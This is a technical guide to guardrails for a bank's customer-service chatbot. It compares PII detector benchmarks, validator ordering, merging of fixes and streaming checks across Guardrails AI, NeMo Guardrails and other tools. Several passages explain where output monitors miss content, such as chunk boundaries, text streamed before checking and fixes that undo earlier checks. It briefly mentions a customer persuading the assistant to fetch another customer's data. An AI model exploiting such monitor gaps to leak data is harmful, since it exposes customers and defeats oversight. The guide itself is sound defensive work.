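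### Why published scores disagree

Presidio had a recall of 0.3905 in the index that Guardrails AI published in 2025, so it missed about six in ten of the items it should have found. Guardrails AI's own combined detector took 0.6526 seconds on a CPU and 0.0695 seconds on a GPU. *New State-of-the-Art Guardrails* (Rajpal, 2024) reports that Presidio took only 0.016 seconds but had an F1 of 0.370, compared with 0.652 for the combined detector.

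Guardrails AI calls Presidio's precision good, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.3905 and an F1 of 0.370. F1 normally lies between precision and recall, so if both figures come from the same test, Presidio's precision was below 0.37, unless Guardrails AI averaged the scores in a way that breaks this rule.

Independent tests have produced quite different scores for Presidio:

| Test | Texts | What counts as a correct detection | Presidio's F1 |
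|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala, customer support | 846 in English | Exact position | 0.430 |
| Uppala, medical | 2,000 synthetic texts in English | Exact position | 0.273 |
| Vats and colleagues | 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages | Any overlap, with the right type | 0.195 |
| *PIIBench* | A collection from ten English sources | Exact position and type | 0.1385 |

Despite its low score, Presidio came first among the eight systems in *PIIBench* (2026). It found none of the benchmark's 23 card numbers, although it has a recognizer for them, possibly because made-up card numbers often fail the checksum. Vats and colleagues tested 51 types of data, including religion and trade union membership, and Presidio has no recognizer for many of them. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.636. The difference was largest for partial mentions, such as initials or the last digits of a number,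 where Claude's recall was 0.84 and Presidio's was 0.02.

Labels can matter as much as the choice of texts. Hsu and Berlin wrote detailed definitions of 12 types of data and had a language model relabel two public test sets. In one of them, AI4Privacy, the model rejected between 59% and 86% of the positive examples in five categories, including passport and card numbers. One rejected example was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was originally labeled as a passport number although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. Words that named the category appeared in 54.2% of the positive examples the model kept, but in only 0.24% of those it rejected.

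Some of the new labels may be wrong. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements in these five categories and agreed with Hsu and Berlin in 68% and 72% of cases. Still, the choice of labels affects how the same detector scores. If it ignores the passport example, that counts as a miss under the original labels but as correct under the new ones. Datasets also differ on whether to label a business phone number, which is the problem the bank has with 020 7946 0018.

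### Scores in other languages

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the detector of that name, which developers can download and run themselves, and several other models on 32 datasets in 14 languages. The table gives F1 scores on customer-support texts. XLM-RoBERTa is a general multilingual model that Uppala trained on 100 labeled examples in each language.

| Language | Presidio | Privacy Filter | XLM-RoBERTa after training |
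|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.430 | 0.596 | Not tested |
| French | 0.414 | 0.620 | 0.756 |
| German | 0.367 | 0.601 | 0.828 |
| Spanish | 0.366 | 0.645 | 0.760 |

The results suggest that the bank should label a hundred of its own Spanish replies before paying for a larger detector. The comparison may make XLM-RoBERTa look better than it is, because Uppala accepted overlapping detections from the version without this training but required exact positions from Privacy Filter. The training examples also came from the same dataset as the test.

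Privacy Filter found most of the personal data in the English support texts, with a recall of 0.841, but its precision was 0.462, so more than half of its detections were wrong. It did much better on data with a regular format, such as email addresses (F1 of 0.975) and phone numbers (0.920), than on people's names (0.394) and postal addresses (0.304).

On a separate test of people's names in general text, Privacy Filter scored 0.397 in English, 0.038 in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. Uppala thinks the languages in the training data are the most likely cause of these differences. Unfamiliar alphabets don't fully explain them, since Hindi scored 0.268, higher than Spanish at about 0.201.

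Combining methods can help where a single detector is weak. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) covers 13 language-country pairs. Patterns combined with a language model reached a recall of 0.605, compared with 0.437 for language models alone and 0.362 for named-entity models, but still missed about four in ten items.

### A vendor's much higher score

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (Kumar, 2026) reports a recall of 0.865 and a precision of 1.000 for Azure PII, Microsoft's hosted service. This looks far better than any of the scores above, but Kumar's company, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that gives customers access to Azure PII, and ran the test through that gateway.

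The test used 400 samples that TrueFoundry wrote or selected by hand, 185 of them without personal data. It gave each sample one verdict, based on whether the service detected anything. If a sample contains a name, an address and an email address, and a detector finds only the email address, the customer still sees the name and address, but the detector's recall on that sample is 1. Recall would be 1/3 if the test counted each item separately, as most of the independent tests do.

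TrueFoundry also set the correct answers separately for each provider, to allow for legitimate disagreements. Azure PII's score of 0.865 against Presidio's 0.3905 therefore doesn't show that Azure PII is more than twice as good, but it is a reason for the bank to include the service in its own test. Mozilla.ai's software sensibly treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same revision of a dataset and match on other test conditions, according to *Benchmarks & Model Cards* in its manual.

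The bank's test set should contain real replies, each labelled with who was reading it. Otherwise, even a perfect score would show only that the detector finds text that looks personal.

### Access control before generation

Access control decides which information a person may obtain, and it can run before the model writes anything. The bank's server knows from the login that the customer is Maria Lopez. When the assistant needs a balance, the server can look it up like this:

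```python
rows = db.execute(
    "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE customer_id = ?",
    (session.customer_id,),
)
```

The customer number comes from the login session. The model cannot change it, so a customer who persuades the assistant to ask for Tom Reed's balance still gets only their own. Tom Reed's £2,310 never enters the prompt, so the model cannot leak it. An output scanner would need to catch the balance whether it was written in digits, in words or in Spanish, or confirmed with a plain "yes".

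The same rule has to cover documents the application retrieves. In the DeepLearning.AI lesson *Ensuring no personal identifiable information (PII) is leaked*, some of the personal data in the example came from the database the retriever searched, not from what the customer typed. TrueFoundry considers retrieved text and tool results the dangerous entry points, because nobody chose to include that personal data when the request was made. If the bank stores all its customers' letters in one collection, it should filter them by customer before the search, so that a letter to Tom Reed can't become the best match for Maria Lopez's question.

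An output validator can imitate part of this. The application could put every amount that Maria Lopez may see into the metadata, and a custom validator could fail any reply containing a different amount. The validator would catch "The balance is £2,310" unless one of her own amounts was the same. It would also reject a correct total of her two accounts if the application had not listed the total, and it would pass "Yes, he is overdrawn". To produce the list, the application has to work out what she is entitled to see, and it could use that to limit what goes into the prompt instead.

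Access control also has gaps. A clerk may have typed Tom Reed's new address into a note on Maria Lopez's file, which she is allowed to read. A programmer may write the wrong customer number into a query. A model can occasionally repeat personal data from its training, which no database rule covers. Detect PII may catch the address in each of these cases, so it is worth running even with access rules in place.

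## Combining validators: order, concurrency and conflicting corrections

The assistant's reply to Maria Lopez contains a wrong fee, a competitor's name and two details that look like personal data. To catch all of these, the bank has to run a chain of validators on the reply. In a sequential chain, the validators run one after another, and each receives the text as the previous one left it. In a concurrent chain, they all start at once on the original text, and the guard reconciles their results afterwards.

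Some checks depend on earlier ones. *Sequential guardrails are now live!*, an announcement from Portkey, which routes requests to language models, gives the example of a compliance check that should run only after another check has removed the personal data. Order doesn't affect the verdict when checks are independent, as when a toxicity classifier and a search for competitors' names both block bad replies without changing them.

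### The same reply in two orders

Suppose the bank's chain contains these four validators:

- Competitor Check deletes a competitor's name.
- Detect PII replaces names and phone numbers with placeholders.
- A grounding check, like the provenance validators, deletes every sentence that its sources do not support. Here the sources are the tariff sheet and the bank's contact page.
- A length check requires 20 to 200 characters and blocks anything else.

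Assume also that the grounding check rejects any sentence with a placeholder in it, because neither source contains one. If Competitor Check runs first, the reply changes like this:

1. Competitor Check: "Hello Maria Lopez, the Gold account costs £4 a month, cheaper than 's. Call us on 020 7946 0018."
2. Detect PII: "Hello `<PERSON>`, the Gold account costs £4 a month, cheaper than 's. Call us on `<PHONE_NUMBER>`."
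3. Grounding check: an empty text, because the sources support neither sentence
4. Length check: fail, at 0 characters

If the grounding check runs first, the steps are:

1. Grounding check: "Call us on 020 7946 0018."
2. Competitor Check: no change
3. Detect PII: "Call us on `<PHONE_NUMBER>`."
4. Length check: pass, at 26 characters

If Detect PII runs before the grounding check, it removes the phone number that the grounding check needs to compare with the contact page, and the chain rejects the reply. If it runs afterwards, it replaces the number in a sentence that the grounding check has already approved, and the chain releases the reply to Maria Lopez with a placeholder where the number she should call had been.

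The order of the validators also changes the log. If the grounding check runs first, it removes the sentence about Northbank, so Competitor Check records a pass. A bank that counted competitor mentions from these results would find none, although the model wrote one.

Even a correction that seems harmless can also keep a later validator from detecting a problem. Guardrails AI's *Handling fix results for streaming* (2024) shows Detect PII changing "JOHN lives IN san FRANCISCO." to "`<PERSON>` lives IN `<LOCATION>`", which a lower-case validator then changes to "`<person>` lives in `<location>`". If the lower-case validator ran first, Detect PII would receive "john lives in san francisco." and might miss the name and the city because they were no longer capitalized.

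Shortening a text carries a similar risk. If a length check cut the bank's reply to 100 characters before Detect PII ran, the reply would end with "Call us on 020 7946". Seven digits may not match any phone pattern, so Detect PII could leave them in place. If the number belonged to another customer, Maria Lopez would then have most of it.

### Fixes that undo earlier checks

A text that has been through every validator in a sequential chain has not necessarily passed them all in its final form. Write P(x) for "text x passes this validator" and f for the fix of any validator that runs later. The earlier result is safe only if, for every text x,

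P(x) implies P(f(x))

The later fix must never make a text fail a check it had passed. The table applies this test to the validators in the example, except that the length check now cuts the end off a long text instead of blocking it.

| Fix | Can it break the competitor check? | The PII check? | The grounding check? | The length check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a competitor's name | – | No | Yes, by leaving a fragment | Yes, the text may be too short |
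| Masking personal data | No | – | Yes, the sources contain no placeholders | Yes, a placeholder may be longer than the original |
| Deleting unsupported sentences | No | No | – | Yes, the text may be too short |
| Cutting the end off | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, "£60" may become "£6" | – |

A placeholder can lengthen a reply slightly, which matters when the reply is already at its length limit. The bank's original reply has 105 characters. If Detect PII masked only the phone number, the reply would grow to 106 and exceed a limit of 105, because the placeholder is one character longer than the number.

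Reordering the validators cannot fully solve this problem. Deleting a sentence can make the reply fail the length check, and shortening the reply can make it fail the grounding check, so whichever validator runs last may invalidate the other's result. The bank could remove this conflict by having the length check block a long reply instead of shortening it.

The more general remedy is for the application to run every validator again on the final text, after all the fixes, with `exception` as the action, and release the text only if they all pass. In the example, this second round would stop "Call us on `<PHONE_NUMBER>`." because the grounding check would reject it. The `fix_reask` action is not a substitute, since it repeats only the validator that made the fix.

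Only replies that have changed need the second round. The application should find them by comparing the original and final texts instead of counting failures, because a Guardrails AI validator can replace the value even when it returns a pass.

A guard that kept applying fixes until nothing failed might never finish. Suppose one validator adds a 30-character notice about fees to any reply without one, and another cuts every reply to 100 characters. The notice brings a 90-character reply to 120 characters, the second validator cuts off most of the notice, and the first validator adds it again. The application therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and a standard reply for when it reaches that limit.

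### Inner fields before outer ones

In structured output, Guardrails AI validates fields before the objects that contain them. In its example, an object contains two smaller objects, foo and bar, each with two fields. The guard validates foo's two fields, then foo, then bar's two fields, then bar.

This order matters when a check on the outer object depends on the inner values. Suppose the bank asks for a price record with a monthly and a yearly figure, and the model writes 4 and 48. A validator on the monthly field corrects 4 to 6. A validator on the whole record then checks whether the yearly figure is twelve times the monthly one, and fails the record because 12 × 6 is 72, not 48. If both validators had received the original record, the second would have passed it, and the website would have shown £6 a month and £48 a year.

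Guardrails AI chose the order for a different reason. It assumed that an object is unlikely to pass if its fields have failed. It now doubts this, because checks on an outer object usually test a property of the container that doesn't depend on the contents, such as the length of a list. It has raised the possibility of running all six checks in the example at once. That would save time when the outer check is on a list's length, but it would let the bank's inconsistent price record through.

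### Which failure action wins

In a concurrent chain, several validators may fail the same text and call for different actions. Guardrails AI settles this separately for each field, treating a plain-text reply as a single field:

1. If a validator's action is exception, the guard raises the error as soon as it evaluates the failure.
2. Otherwise, the guard collects the results of all the validators on the field. If any failure calls for filter or refrain, the guard returns whichever of these finished first.
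3. If there is none, but one or more failures call for a reask, the guard merges them into a single request to the model.
4. If only fixes remain, the guard merges the corrected texts.

The noop action doesn't need to be in the list because it doesn't change the value. A fix_reask counts as a fix if the corrected value passes its second check, and as a reask if it doesn't. A custom function counts as whichever action matches the value it returns.

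Here is how the rules apply to the bank's reply:

| Failures and their actions | Result |
|---|---|
| GoldFee: exception; Detect PII: fix | An error, with no text |
| Competitor Check: refrain; GoldFee: reask | No text and no second attempt |
| GoldFee: reask; Detect PII: fix | A new request to the model, without the masked text |
| Competitor Check: fix; Detect PII: fix | A merged text without Northbank or the personal data |

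The priority is broadly cautious, since withholding a text takes precedence over repairing it. It can still surprise a developer who has set one validator to reask for a minor fault and another to refrain for a doubtful one. If both validators fail, the reask never happens, even if a second attempt would have fixed both faults.

The rule for filter and refrain also allows the result to vary from one run to the next. Suppose the fee field fails two validators, one set to filter and the other to refrain. The website receives the record without the fee if the filter validator finishes first, and nothing if the refrain validator does. A slow network connection could determine which finishes first, so the bank should avoid using both actions on one field.

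### Merging two fixes

Guardrails AI built its method for merging validators' corrections to handle streamed text, where validators finish at different points, and also uses it when validators run concurrently on complete texts. Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* describes the method as a modified version of three-merge, a small Python library.

A three-way merge compares two edited texts with the original they both came from, called the base. It works in three steps:

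1. The code finds the differences between the base and the first edited text.
2. It finds the differences between the base and the second edited text.
3. It applies both sets of changes to the base, and treats it as a conflict if they alter the same place in different ways.

The Spyder Project's *three-merge* library merges two edited copies of the same text. In one example, the original string is "123456789101112". One copy has an extra 0 at the beginning and the other has an extra 13 at the end, so the merged string has both. In another example, one copy has an "a" after the 3 and the other has a "b" there. These edits conflict, so the library writes both into the result, giving "123<<<<<<< ++ a ======= ++ b >>>>>>>456789101112".

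Programmers know these markers from Git, a tool for managing versions of code, and expect to resolve such conflicts by hand, but nobody does this for a chatbot's reply. If two of the bank's validators each added a different sentence to the end of a message, the unmodified library could send Maria Lopez both sentences with the markers between them.

The merge in Guardrails AI's own example goes well:

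| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Original | JOE is FUNNY and LIVES in NEW york |
| Fix from Detect PII | `<PERSON>` is FUNNY and lives in `<LOCATION>` |
| Fix from the lower-case validator | joe is funny and lives in new york |
| Merged | `<PERSON>` is funny and lives in `<LOCATION>` |

The merged text is safe to show, but it would fail the lower-case validator because the placeholders are in capitals. The same validators would have produced "`<person>`" in a sequential chain with Detect PII first. Code that searches for one form of the placeholder may stop working when the chain changes modes.

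Both validators changed "JOE", and the merge happened to keep the placeholder. If it had kept "joe", the reader would have seen the name. Guardrails AI warns that the merge can "mangle output" when validators replace overlapping parts of a text, as they did here, but adds that few validators offer fixes and that those fixes usually merge well.

Three-merge can combine corrections wrongly, partly because it compares texts character by character and receives only the finished texts, not the positions of the characters each validator replaced. "JOE" and "`<PERSON>`" both contain an O, so three-merge could treat that O as unchanged by Detect PII.

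If the bank's four validators ran concurrently, most of their corrections would overlap. Competitor Check deletes nine characters from the first sentence, Detect PII replaces eleven others, and the grounding check deletes the whole sentence. Only the change to the phone number doesn't overlap with another correction. A good merge would produce "Call us on `<PHONE_NUMBER>`.", while a poor one might leave a stray placeholder from the deleted sentence. The length check would have passed the original 105 characters, regardless of the merged text's length.

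### When a guard changes from concurrent to sequential

Whether a developer gets merged fixes or successive ones can depend on where the code runs. The ordinary Guard class in Guardrails AI validates concurrently only if all these conditions hold:

- The environment variable GUARDRAILS_PROCESS_COUNT is unset or greater than 1.
- Python has an event loop available, which is the scheduler that lets one task proceed while another waits.
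- That event loop is not already running.

Otherwise the guard runs the validators and applies their failure actions in the order in which the developer defined the validators. Notebooks and many web servers already have a running event loop, so the same code might merge fixes when a developer tests it in a script but pass them from one validator to the next on the bank's website.

In *Feature Request*, GitHub user discretedeamon asked Guardrails AI for an option to run validators in parallel, because Guard.parse() was running them one after another and the delays added up. Guardrails AI's conditions are one possible explanation. Another is that the user had an older version, which, according to Guardrails AI, ran the validators on a text in parallel only if the developer had marked them to run in separate processes.

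Developers can choose the mode. The AsyncGuard class always validates concurrently, which suits a chain of independent checks that only block. Setting GUARDRAILS_RUN_SYNC to true forces sequential validation, which is safer when any validator changes the text. A chain tested in one mode needs retesting before the bank uses it in the other.

### Latency as a sum and as a maximum

A sequential chain takes as long as all its validators together, while a concurrent chain takes about as long as its slowest:

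sequential time = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

concurrent time = the largest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ

Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the manual for a component that checks traffic to language models, gives lower latency as the main benefit of running guards in parallel. The saving depends on the mix of validators. Suppose Presidio takes 0.016 seconds, Llama Guard 0.83 and an LLM judge for grounding 2.0, as measured in the separate tests in earlier sections. Together they take 2.846 seconds in sequence and 2.0 concurrently, a saving of 30%. Without Llama Guard, the sequence takes 2.016 seconds, so concurrency saves less than 1% and may not be worth having to merge fixes.

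The formula for concurrent time also assumes that the validators don't compete for the same processor. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running checks in parallel when they call outside services and so spend most of their time waiting. It warns that parallel execution might not help, and can add overhead, when the checks keep the processor busy.

Concurrency also makes occasional delays more noticeable, because the customer always waits for the slowest judge. If each of three judges independently takes longer than 3 seconds on 5% of calls, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

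A sequential chain has a different way of saving time. If a cheap validator runs first and blocks the reply, the expensive ones don't have to run. For validators A and B, the average time with A first is

t(A) + (1 − p(A)) × t(B)

where p(A) is the share of replies that A blocks. Comparing this with the time for the opposite order shows that A should go first if t(A)/p(A) is smaller than t(B)/p(B). A validator deserves an early place if it is fast and blocks often. One that is fast but almost never blocks saves little wherever it stands.

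Suppose a pattern search takes 0.01 seconds and blocks 20% of replies, while a judge takes 2 seconds and blocks 10%. Running the search first takes an average of 0.01 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.61 seconds, while running the judge first takes 2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.009 seconds. Running both at once and waiting for both takes 2 seconds. Running the search first is fastest on average here and saves the cost of 20% of the judge calls, although a reply that passes both checks takes 0.01 seconds longer than it would if they ran at once.

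Early exit works only with actions that stop the chain. If the search masks a word or logs a failure, the judge still has to run.

A bank can also reduce latency by combining several criteria in one prompt. Adversarial tests of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, exposed problems that its team did not expect to solve by changing the prompt. The team's decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), then compared a separate model call for each check with one call for all of them. Separate calls were more transparent and flexible, but they used more tokens, cost more, took longer and were more likely to hit rate limits. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* recommends one prompt for each concern, so that a team can tune, audit or disable each check without affecting the others.

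Input checks can run while the model generates its reply, which NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* calls speculative generation. If a check blocks the request, the software cancels the call or discards the reply. If 2% of requests are unsafe, the other 98% lose little or no time to input checks, but the operator pays for some text that nobody will read. Checks on a complete reply cannot overlap with the model call, because they need the reply first.

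### How other systems arrange their checks

Other products use some of the same methods but deal with conflicting changes differently:

| System | How output checks run | How it limits conflicting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Concurrently or in order, depending on the conditions above | Ranks the actions and merges fixes |
| NeMo Guardrails | In the configured order, or in parallel if the developer chooses | Advises sequential mode for checks that change text |
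| OpenAI's guardrails library | Together, on the same text | Can mask input in a separate, earlier stage |
| Databricks | Up to three blocking checks together, then one that edits | Allows only one editing check per phase |
| TrueFoundry | Editing checks by priority, then blocking checks | Runs the editing checks one at a time |
| Cloudera | In an order that the developer cannot change | Runs everything in sequence |

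NeMo Guardrails takes its list of rails from a configuration file. According to NVIDIA, self-check rails, which use a language model to judge the text, run in the listed order and stop when one blocks it. The `parallel` setting makes the rails run at the same time. In that mode, NVIDIA's code starts a separate event loop for each rail from the same current events, so if one rail masks a name, another may still check the unmasked text. NVIDIA warns that changes to the input can then depend on timing and produce different results from sequential mode.

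If a configuration isn't supported by IORails, the optional NeMo Guardrails engine for parallel checks, NeMo Guardrails automatically falls back to its standard engine and only gives a warning. Developers can set `require_iorails` to true to get an error instead.

A rail returns an explicit outcome of allow, block or transform. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a transform can replace the user's message, the model's reply or the retrieved passages, but it cannot contain two replacements for the same item. This rule applies within a single rail, so it doesn't resolve conflicts between two rails that both rewrite the reply.

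Explicit outcomes also prevent confusion about what a return value means. Previously, a rail could return true or false, and true meant "safe" in some rails and "unsafe" in others. A developer who mixed up the conventions could build a chain that blocked good replies and released bad ones. The runtime no longer infers a decision from true or false.

NeMo Guardrails can also run Guardrails AI validators, but it chains them differently from a guard. According to NVIDIA, the developer lists a separate flow for each validator, and each flow decides whether to block by reading a true-or-false value derived from validation_passed. The flows therefore don't use Guardrails AI's priority of actions or its merge. A bank that moves Detect PII from Guardrails AI to NeMo Guardrails may expect the validator to mask names, but a flow that reads only the true-or-false value can block or release the reply,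 not insert the masked text.

**OpenAI's library** runs checks in three stages. According to its *Quickstart*, preflight checks run before the model call and can mask personal data, input checks run alongside the call, and output checks run on the finished text. Within a stage, all checks receive the same text, and up to ten run at once by default.

OpenAI's *Runtime* describes this library's function as aborting on the first failed check. In the code, however, the function waits for every check to finish and then raises the failure that comes first in the configured list. Blocking a bad reply therefore takes as long as passing a good one, but the reported failure doesn't depend on which check was fastest.

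Databricks handles conflicting fixes more simply, by allowing only one check that edits the text in each phase. The blocking checks run first, and the gateway rejects the text as soon as one of them triggers. If they all pass, the editing check runs. The delay is the time taken by the slowest blocking check plus that of the editing check. Databricks allows up to 30 seconds for each call, so one phase could take up to a minute.

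However, the blocking checks never run on the edited text. A language model does the editing, and it could change the fee while masking Maria Lopez's name. No later check in the phase would detect that error.

**TrueFoundry** uses the opposite order. According to its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, the checks that edit a reply run first, one at a time, and the checks that only block then examine the result. This comes closest to the second round that a sound chain needs, but the bank would still need to add a blocking version of each editing check, because one edit may undo another. TrueFoundry also runs blocking checks on the input while the model writes, which reduces the total time in its timing diagram from 15 units to 12.

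**Cloudera** fixes the whole sequence in advance. Its *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* runs inputs through keyword and pattern filters, then PII masking, then the bank's own checks, and finally the LLM judges. This saves judge calls when a keyword or pattern filter blocks the message. Outputs go through PII masking first, then the bank's own checks and an output judge.

The fixed order keeps developers from arranging the checks badly, but it doesn't suit every reply. The keyword filter runs only on inputs, so the bank would need a custom check to find "Northbank" in a reply. The output judge may also receive "Call us on `<PHONE_NUMBER>`.", which doesn't show whether the model wrote the right number. To verify the number, the bank would have to check it before the reply reached Cloudera's chain or stop masking phone numbers.

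## Checking text while it is being generated

Streaming means sending a reply to the user piece by piece as the model writes it. A model that produces 40 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write a 400-token reply, but with streaming the customer can start reading almost at once. Validators complicate streaming because each needs a certain amount of text before it can return a result. The bank's website must either hold the text back until it has been checked or show it first and check it afterwards. If it shows the text first, it can still erase "£4" from the screen, but Maria Lopez may have read it by then.

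The guard could check all of a short reply before the customer noticed a delay. The reply to Maria Lopez, for example, has about 30 tokens, which take less than a second to generate. Streaming matters more for a long answer, such as a comparison of all the bank's accounts.

### How much text a validator collects

Models stream text in small pieces, often a single word or part of one. Guardrails AI used to run its validators on all the text received so far. As pieces A, B and C arrived, the validators checked A, then AB, then ABC, according to Guardrails AI's *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures* (2024). This gave them all the available context, but they checked the beginning of the reply repeatedly.

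Under the design that replaced it in August 2024, each validator has a chunk strategy, which sets how much text it collects before it runs. This can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole output, and Guardrails AI's *Streaming* gives one sentence as the default. The process works like this:

1. The guard passes each new piece of text to every validator.
2. A validator that doesn't have enough text yet stores the piece and returns None instead of a verdict.
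3. When its sentence or paragraph is complete, the validator checks it and returns a pass or a failure.
4. If one piece contains several sentences, the validator splits it and checks each sentence separately.

Suppose a reply has ten sentences of equal length that arrive one at a time. The old design processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sentences, and the new one processes 10. For n sentences, the totals are n(n + 1)/2 and n, so for a 20-sentence reply the old design would process 210 sentences and the new one 20.

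The difference grows if the pieces are shorter than a sentence. If each of the ten sentences has 20 tokens and the tokens arrive one at a time, the old design processes 20,100 tokens and the new one 200. This hardly matters for a pattern search, but an LLM judge billed by the token would cost about a hundred times as much with the old design.

The saving comes with a loss of context. For example, "It has no travel insurance" is true of the bank's Silver account but false of its Gold account, and a validator that receives only this sentence can't determine which account "it" refers to. Collecting the whole reply provides that context but delays the verdict until the model has finished.

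Guardrails AI counts the positions of error spans from the start of each chunk, so an application that applied them to the full output would highlight the wrong words from the second chunk on. The method `error_spans_in_output` returns positions in the full output.

### Which failure actions work in a stream

Without streaming, a guard can pass one validator's fix to the next validator. In a stream, this fails when the validators collect different amounts of text. Suppose Detect PII checks sentences and a politeness validator checks paragraphs. When Detect PII has masked a name in the first sentence, the politeness validator is still collecting the original text, without the mask.

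Guardrails AI therefore makes the guard wait until every validator has enough text to produce a result, then merges the corrections as it does for concurrent validators. The length of the wait depends on the validator that collects the most text. If one validator needs the whole reply, the bank gains nothing from streaming because the customer sees no text until the reply is complete.

Guardrails AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether fixes work in a stream. A table in its guide to errors lists only noop and exception as supporting streaming, but another page explains how the guard merges streamed fixes. The table is probably out of date, since the guide to version 0.6.0 says the 0.5 versions added merged fixes to asynchronous streaming, and the page with the table is also outdated on retries. The guide to version 0.11.0, from summer 2026, lists no change to streaming.

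| Action | Supported, according to the table | What to expect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| noop | Yes | The text continues, and the log records the failure |
| exception | Yes | The stream stops, but earlier sentences remain on the screen |
| fix | No | Merged corrections, after a wait for the slowest validator |
| filter, refrain | No | At best, the guard drops the passage it is holding |
| reask, fix_reask | No | No second attempt, and possibly an error partway through the reply |

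Reasks work poorly with streaming because the new reply would begin after the customer had read part of the old one. Refrain also loses much of its purpose. Before relying on any action other than noop and exception, the bank should test it on its own version, using a reply that fails in the second or third sentence instead of the first.

### Sending text before or after the check

NeMo Guardrails divides a stream by token count. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes three main settings:

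- `chunk_size` is the number of new tokens in each check, 200 by default.
- `context_size` is the number of tokens from the previous chunk that the next check reads again, 50 by default.
- `stream_first` determines whether the user receives a chunk before the check, and is on by default.

The first check reads tokens 1 to 200 and the second reads tokens 151 to 400. For a 1,000-token reply, the checks read 200 + 4 × 250 = 1,200 tokens, 20% more than the reply contains. NVIDIA also gives a faster configuration, with 50-token chunks and a 20-token overlap. At 40 tokens a second, the first chunk is complete after 1.25 seconds, compared with 5 seconds by default, but the same reply needs 20 checks instead of 5. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection, and warns that 128-token chunks may miss violations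 that cross a chunk boundary.

With `stream_first` on, the bank's customers can read text that later fails a check. The whole reply to Maria Lopez fits in one chunk, so she would receive the wrong fee and the competitor's name before any rail ran. If a rail then blocked the reply, NeMo Guardrails would end the stream with an error object, and the bank's code would have to remove the text from the screen.

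It isn't clear how much time this saves. The diagram in NVIDIA's configuration guide shows the software collecting a full chunk before sending anything under either setting. If so, sending first would save only the time the check takes, around a second for a typical guard model. The blog post instead describes tokens going to the user as the model generates them, which would also save the wait for the chunk. The bank should measure the difference before it accepts the exposure.

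By default, OpenAI's library completes every check before it shows any of the reply. In its streaming mode, it still runs the preflight and input checks first, but then sends the reply straight to the user while the output checks run. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that text that fails a check may briefly appear, and recommends this mode only for low-risk applications where speed matters. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon Bedrock by default holds back one or more chunks of the reply until its checks have finished, then releases them.

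### Three replies that are hard to check in pieces

Suppose the assistant is about to reveal another customer's details and writes "His number is 020 7946 0321." If a chunk ends after "7946", Detect PII finds no complete number in it, and without an overlap the next chunk would contain only the last four digits. NeMo's overlap includes the end of the first chunk in the second check, which can then match the whole number. But the first chunk passed its check, so the customer already has seven of the eleven digits, even with `stream_first` off. To prevent this, the application would have to hold back the end of each chunk until the next check had passed.

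Checking text one sentence at a time keeps a phone number together, as long as the code finds the end of the sentence correctly. A poorly written splitter might divide "020.7946.0321" at the full stops.

A validator that checks each sentence as it is generated can fail a claim that the assistant is about to correct. Suppose the assistant writes: "The Gold account costs £4 a month. Sorry, that was last year's fee. It is now £6." The full reply is accurate, but GoldFee fails the first sentence. If the action is `exception`, the customer never sees the correction. If the action is `fix`, the customer reads a false statement about last year's fee: "The Gold account costs £6 a month. Sorry, that was last year's fee. It is now £6." An LLM judge could accept the original reply if it read all three sentences together, but the first sentence gives no sign that a correction will follow.

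A reply can also turn bad partway through. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that calls poaching illegal and damaging, continues with "However", and then offers a step-by-step guide. A validator is right to pass the opening, so a reply that has passed several checks still needs the remaining ones.

Guardrails AI gives politeness as an example of a check that may need more than one sentence, because sentences that seem polite individually can be rude together. Suppose a bank's customer complains that the local branch has closed, and the assistant answers, "We value every customer. The next branch is only twelve miles away. Enjoy the walk." No sentence is rude by itself, but the reply is sarcastic. A paragraph-level validator could catch the insult, but the customer would have to wait for each paragraph. The bank might prefer to check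 each sentence for personal data before releasing it and review politeness later in an offline evaluation, because a sarcastic reply does less damage than a leaked phone number.

### What early stopping gains and misses

A classifier trained on complete replies may misjudge a partial one. Li and colleagues name Guardrails AI and Protect AI among the frameworks that use classifiers this way. They trained several models on complete replies, then tested them both on whole replies and after each new token. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, correctly passed 93.3% of harmless replies when it checked them whole, but only 63.2% when it checked them after each token. The share of harmful replies it caught rose from 92.3% to 98.4%. ModernBERT, a much smaller model, had a smaller drop in the share of harmless replies it passed, from 96.9% to 90.7%.

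Part of the loss comes from the number of checks. Researchers normally count a streamed reply as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) does. If each check wrongly triggered 0.5% of the time and the errors were independent, ten sentence checks would stop 4.9% of harmless replies, and 160 token checks would stop 55%. Real errors on overlapping text are not independent, so the true figures would be lower. Since Guardrails AI now checks by sentence, its users probably lose fewer harmless replies than the token-by-token test suggests.

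Li and colleagues then built a classifier for unfinished text, the Streaming Content Monitor. It scores each token as it arrives without re-encoding the earlier text, so it keeps the context that Guardrails AI dropped to save computation. They also trained it to predict whether the complete reply would be harmful. The 7-billion-parameter version passed 97.7% of harmless replies and caught 97.2% of harmful ones, after reading 18% of the tokens on average.

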